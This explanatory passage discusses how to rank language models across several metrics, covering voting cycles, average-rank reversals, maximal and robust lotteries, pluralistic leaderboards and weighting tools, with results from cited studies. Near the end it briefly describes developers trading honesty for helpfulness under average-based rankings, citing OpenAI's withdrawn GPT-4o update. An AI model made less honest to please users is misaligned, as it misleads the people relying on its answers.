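Majority voting can violate condition 2. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from a test of formal logic. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Each model lost to another on two of the three metrics, so majority voting produced no winner.

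Ranking the models by their average position avoids such circles but violates condition 4. In the running example, A comes first, third and first, and C comes second every time, so A has the better average. Now add two models with scores of 75, 65, 75 and 74, 64, 74. Both are worse than B and C on every quality, but they beat A on honesty, where A drops from third to fifth. A's positions now add up to 7 and C's to 6, so C overtakes A although neither model's scores have changed.

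Gordienko and colleagues found both problems in published test results for 23 language models on 57 subjects. They searched through combinations of accuracy and efficiency metrics and found a circle in 51 subjects. In 44 subjects, adding a model reversed the order of two others when models were ranked by average position.

A search like this shows that the problems exist, but not how often developers would run into them. Across 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases. The figure was almost 100% when the metrics were three measures of accuracy, but 81% when they were one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are probably more like the mixed set, because they are meant to measure different things.

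If the ranking contains a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model beats all the others. If none does, they suggest reporting a shortlist, the smallest group in which every member beats every model outside it. In a separate collection of 80 datasets, 40 gave a consistent ranking, another 21 had a single winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 allowed a shortlist.

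Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule receives only rankings. A weighted average of scores can meet all five conditions in the form that applies to scores, because the order of A and C then depends only on their own scores. But the scores must be comparable across qualities. An average requires knowing how many points of helpfulness a point of honesty is worth, while the worst-score rule requires the same number to mean the same level of quality on every scale.

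Expressing every score as a percentage doesn't put the scores on a common scale, as the easy helpfulness tasks showed. A developer could build a common scale by asking people which trade-offs they would accept, or by estimating how much harm each kind of failure does. Both methods still require a value judgement, but they make it explicit.

### Rankings for people who want different things

Rankings of models differ between people as well as between qualities, and a Bradley-Terry rating averages over the differences between people. One alternative from voting theory is a maximal lottery, which gives each model a probability instead of a rank. A model drawn with these probabilities wins, on average, at least half the votes against any opponent. If one model beats every other, it gets 100%. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by 60 to 40, each model gets one third.

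Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that this method still neglects some groups. On Arena votes, the lottery assigned all its probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, although people writing in some languages liked it much less than others did. For the five pairs of models that most divided the language groups, two randomly chosen groups favoured different models 42% to 47% of the time. For example, Claude Opus 4 with extended reasoning was stronger overall, but Gemini 2.0 Flash was much more popular among people writing in languages other than English.

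They therefore propose robust lotteries, which maximise the win rate in the group where the lottery does worst. On the same votes, this produced a mixture of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, the worst-served groups did better and the best-served groups did slightly worse. Adding weaker copies of a model leaves the other models' probabilities unchanged, so a company can't shift them by submitting many weaker variants.

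A lottery is awkward for someone who needs one assistant, but they can use the models in it as a shortlist. The result depends on which groups the researchers protect. For example, dividing voters by language would not protect people who care unusually strongly about honesty if those people are spread across all languages.

In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) keep a single ranking but make room near the top for models that large minorities prefer, without defining the groups beforehand. In their example, 60% of users rank six models from a to f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. A Bradley-Terry ranking follows the majority, so someone who tries its top three models will not see f, the favourite of 40% of users.

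Under their rule, no more than one user in k should prefer some excluded model to all of the top k. Here k is 3 and 40% is more than a third, so f belongs in the top three. The usual votes can't reveal this problem, because every pair could have the same results in a population where everyone's favourite is a, b or c. The method therefore needs several comparisons from each person.

In tests based on Arena data, the Bradley-Terry ranking sometimes broke this rule, and the new method came much closer to meeting it. However, the proven guarantee is weak for short lists. For a single group of k models, it allows roughly 16/k of users to prefer an excluded model, so it rules out nothing for groups of 16 or fewer.

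Jung and colleagues offer a tool that lets people choose categories of Arena prompts, set the weight of each, and see how the ranking changes. Someone choosing a model to tutor teenagers could drop the software prompts, which make up about 30% of the data, and emphasise history and science. These choices can change a model's rank a lot. For example, minimax-m1 ranks 19th overall but first in mathematics.

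Ten people who had built or evaluated AI models tried the tool, and the team reports that it helped them look beyond the overall ranking. But ten interviews can't show that people choose better models this way. The tool weights subjects, not qualities. A version for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness would need a separate score for each, which Arena's votes don't provide.

Such a tool could also give people false confidence. In the running example, raising the weight on honesty from 43% to 45% changes the winner from A to C, and few people know their own priorities that precisely. Someone who already likes a model could also adjust the weights until it wins.

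### The case for one number and the case against

The best argument for a single number is that a buyer has to choose one assistant and PPO needs one score for every answer. A single official score also makes companies easier to hold to account, because a company with a dozen scores can advertise whichever looks best.

These needs don't all require the same number, though. A buyer has to choose a winner, and can do that with thresholds instead of an average. Training requires a score for each answer, but Safe RLHF shows that the weights behind the score can change, and nobody has to publish it as a measure of quality. For accountability, limits announced in advance may work better than an average. A company can truthfully advertise A's average of 80 as the highest of the three, but it can't truthfully say that A meets a minimum of 70 for honesty.

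Ranking models by an average also gives companies an incentive to make the wrong changes. A developer who turns model C into model A raises the equally weighted average by two points while making the model ten points less honest. If users notice helpfulness sooner than dishonesty, companies will also face commercial pressure to make such changes. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update suggests that this pressure is real.

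Defenders of averages can reply that the weights were wrong. If honesty counted for half, turning C into A would lower the average by one point. They can also say that thresholds create bad incentives too, because a developer whose model scores 70 for honesty gains nothing by reaching 80. Readers who see three separate scores will still combine them somehow, and some may look only at the first column.

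The reply about weights is sound, but it only helps if the developer knows the right weights and the scales stay fixed. Limits are easier to defend than weights for failures that no amount of helpfulness should excuse, and a developer can tighten them as models improve. For the remaining trade-offs, a leaderboard could publish the separate scores and the range of weights over which each model ranks first.
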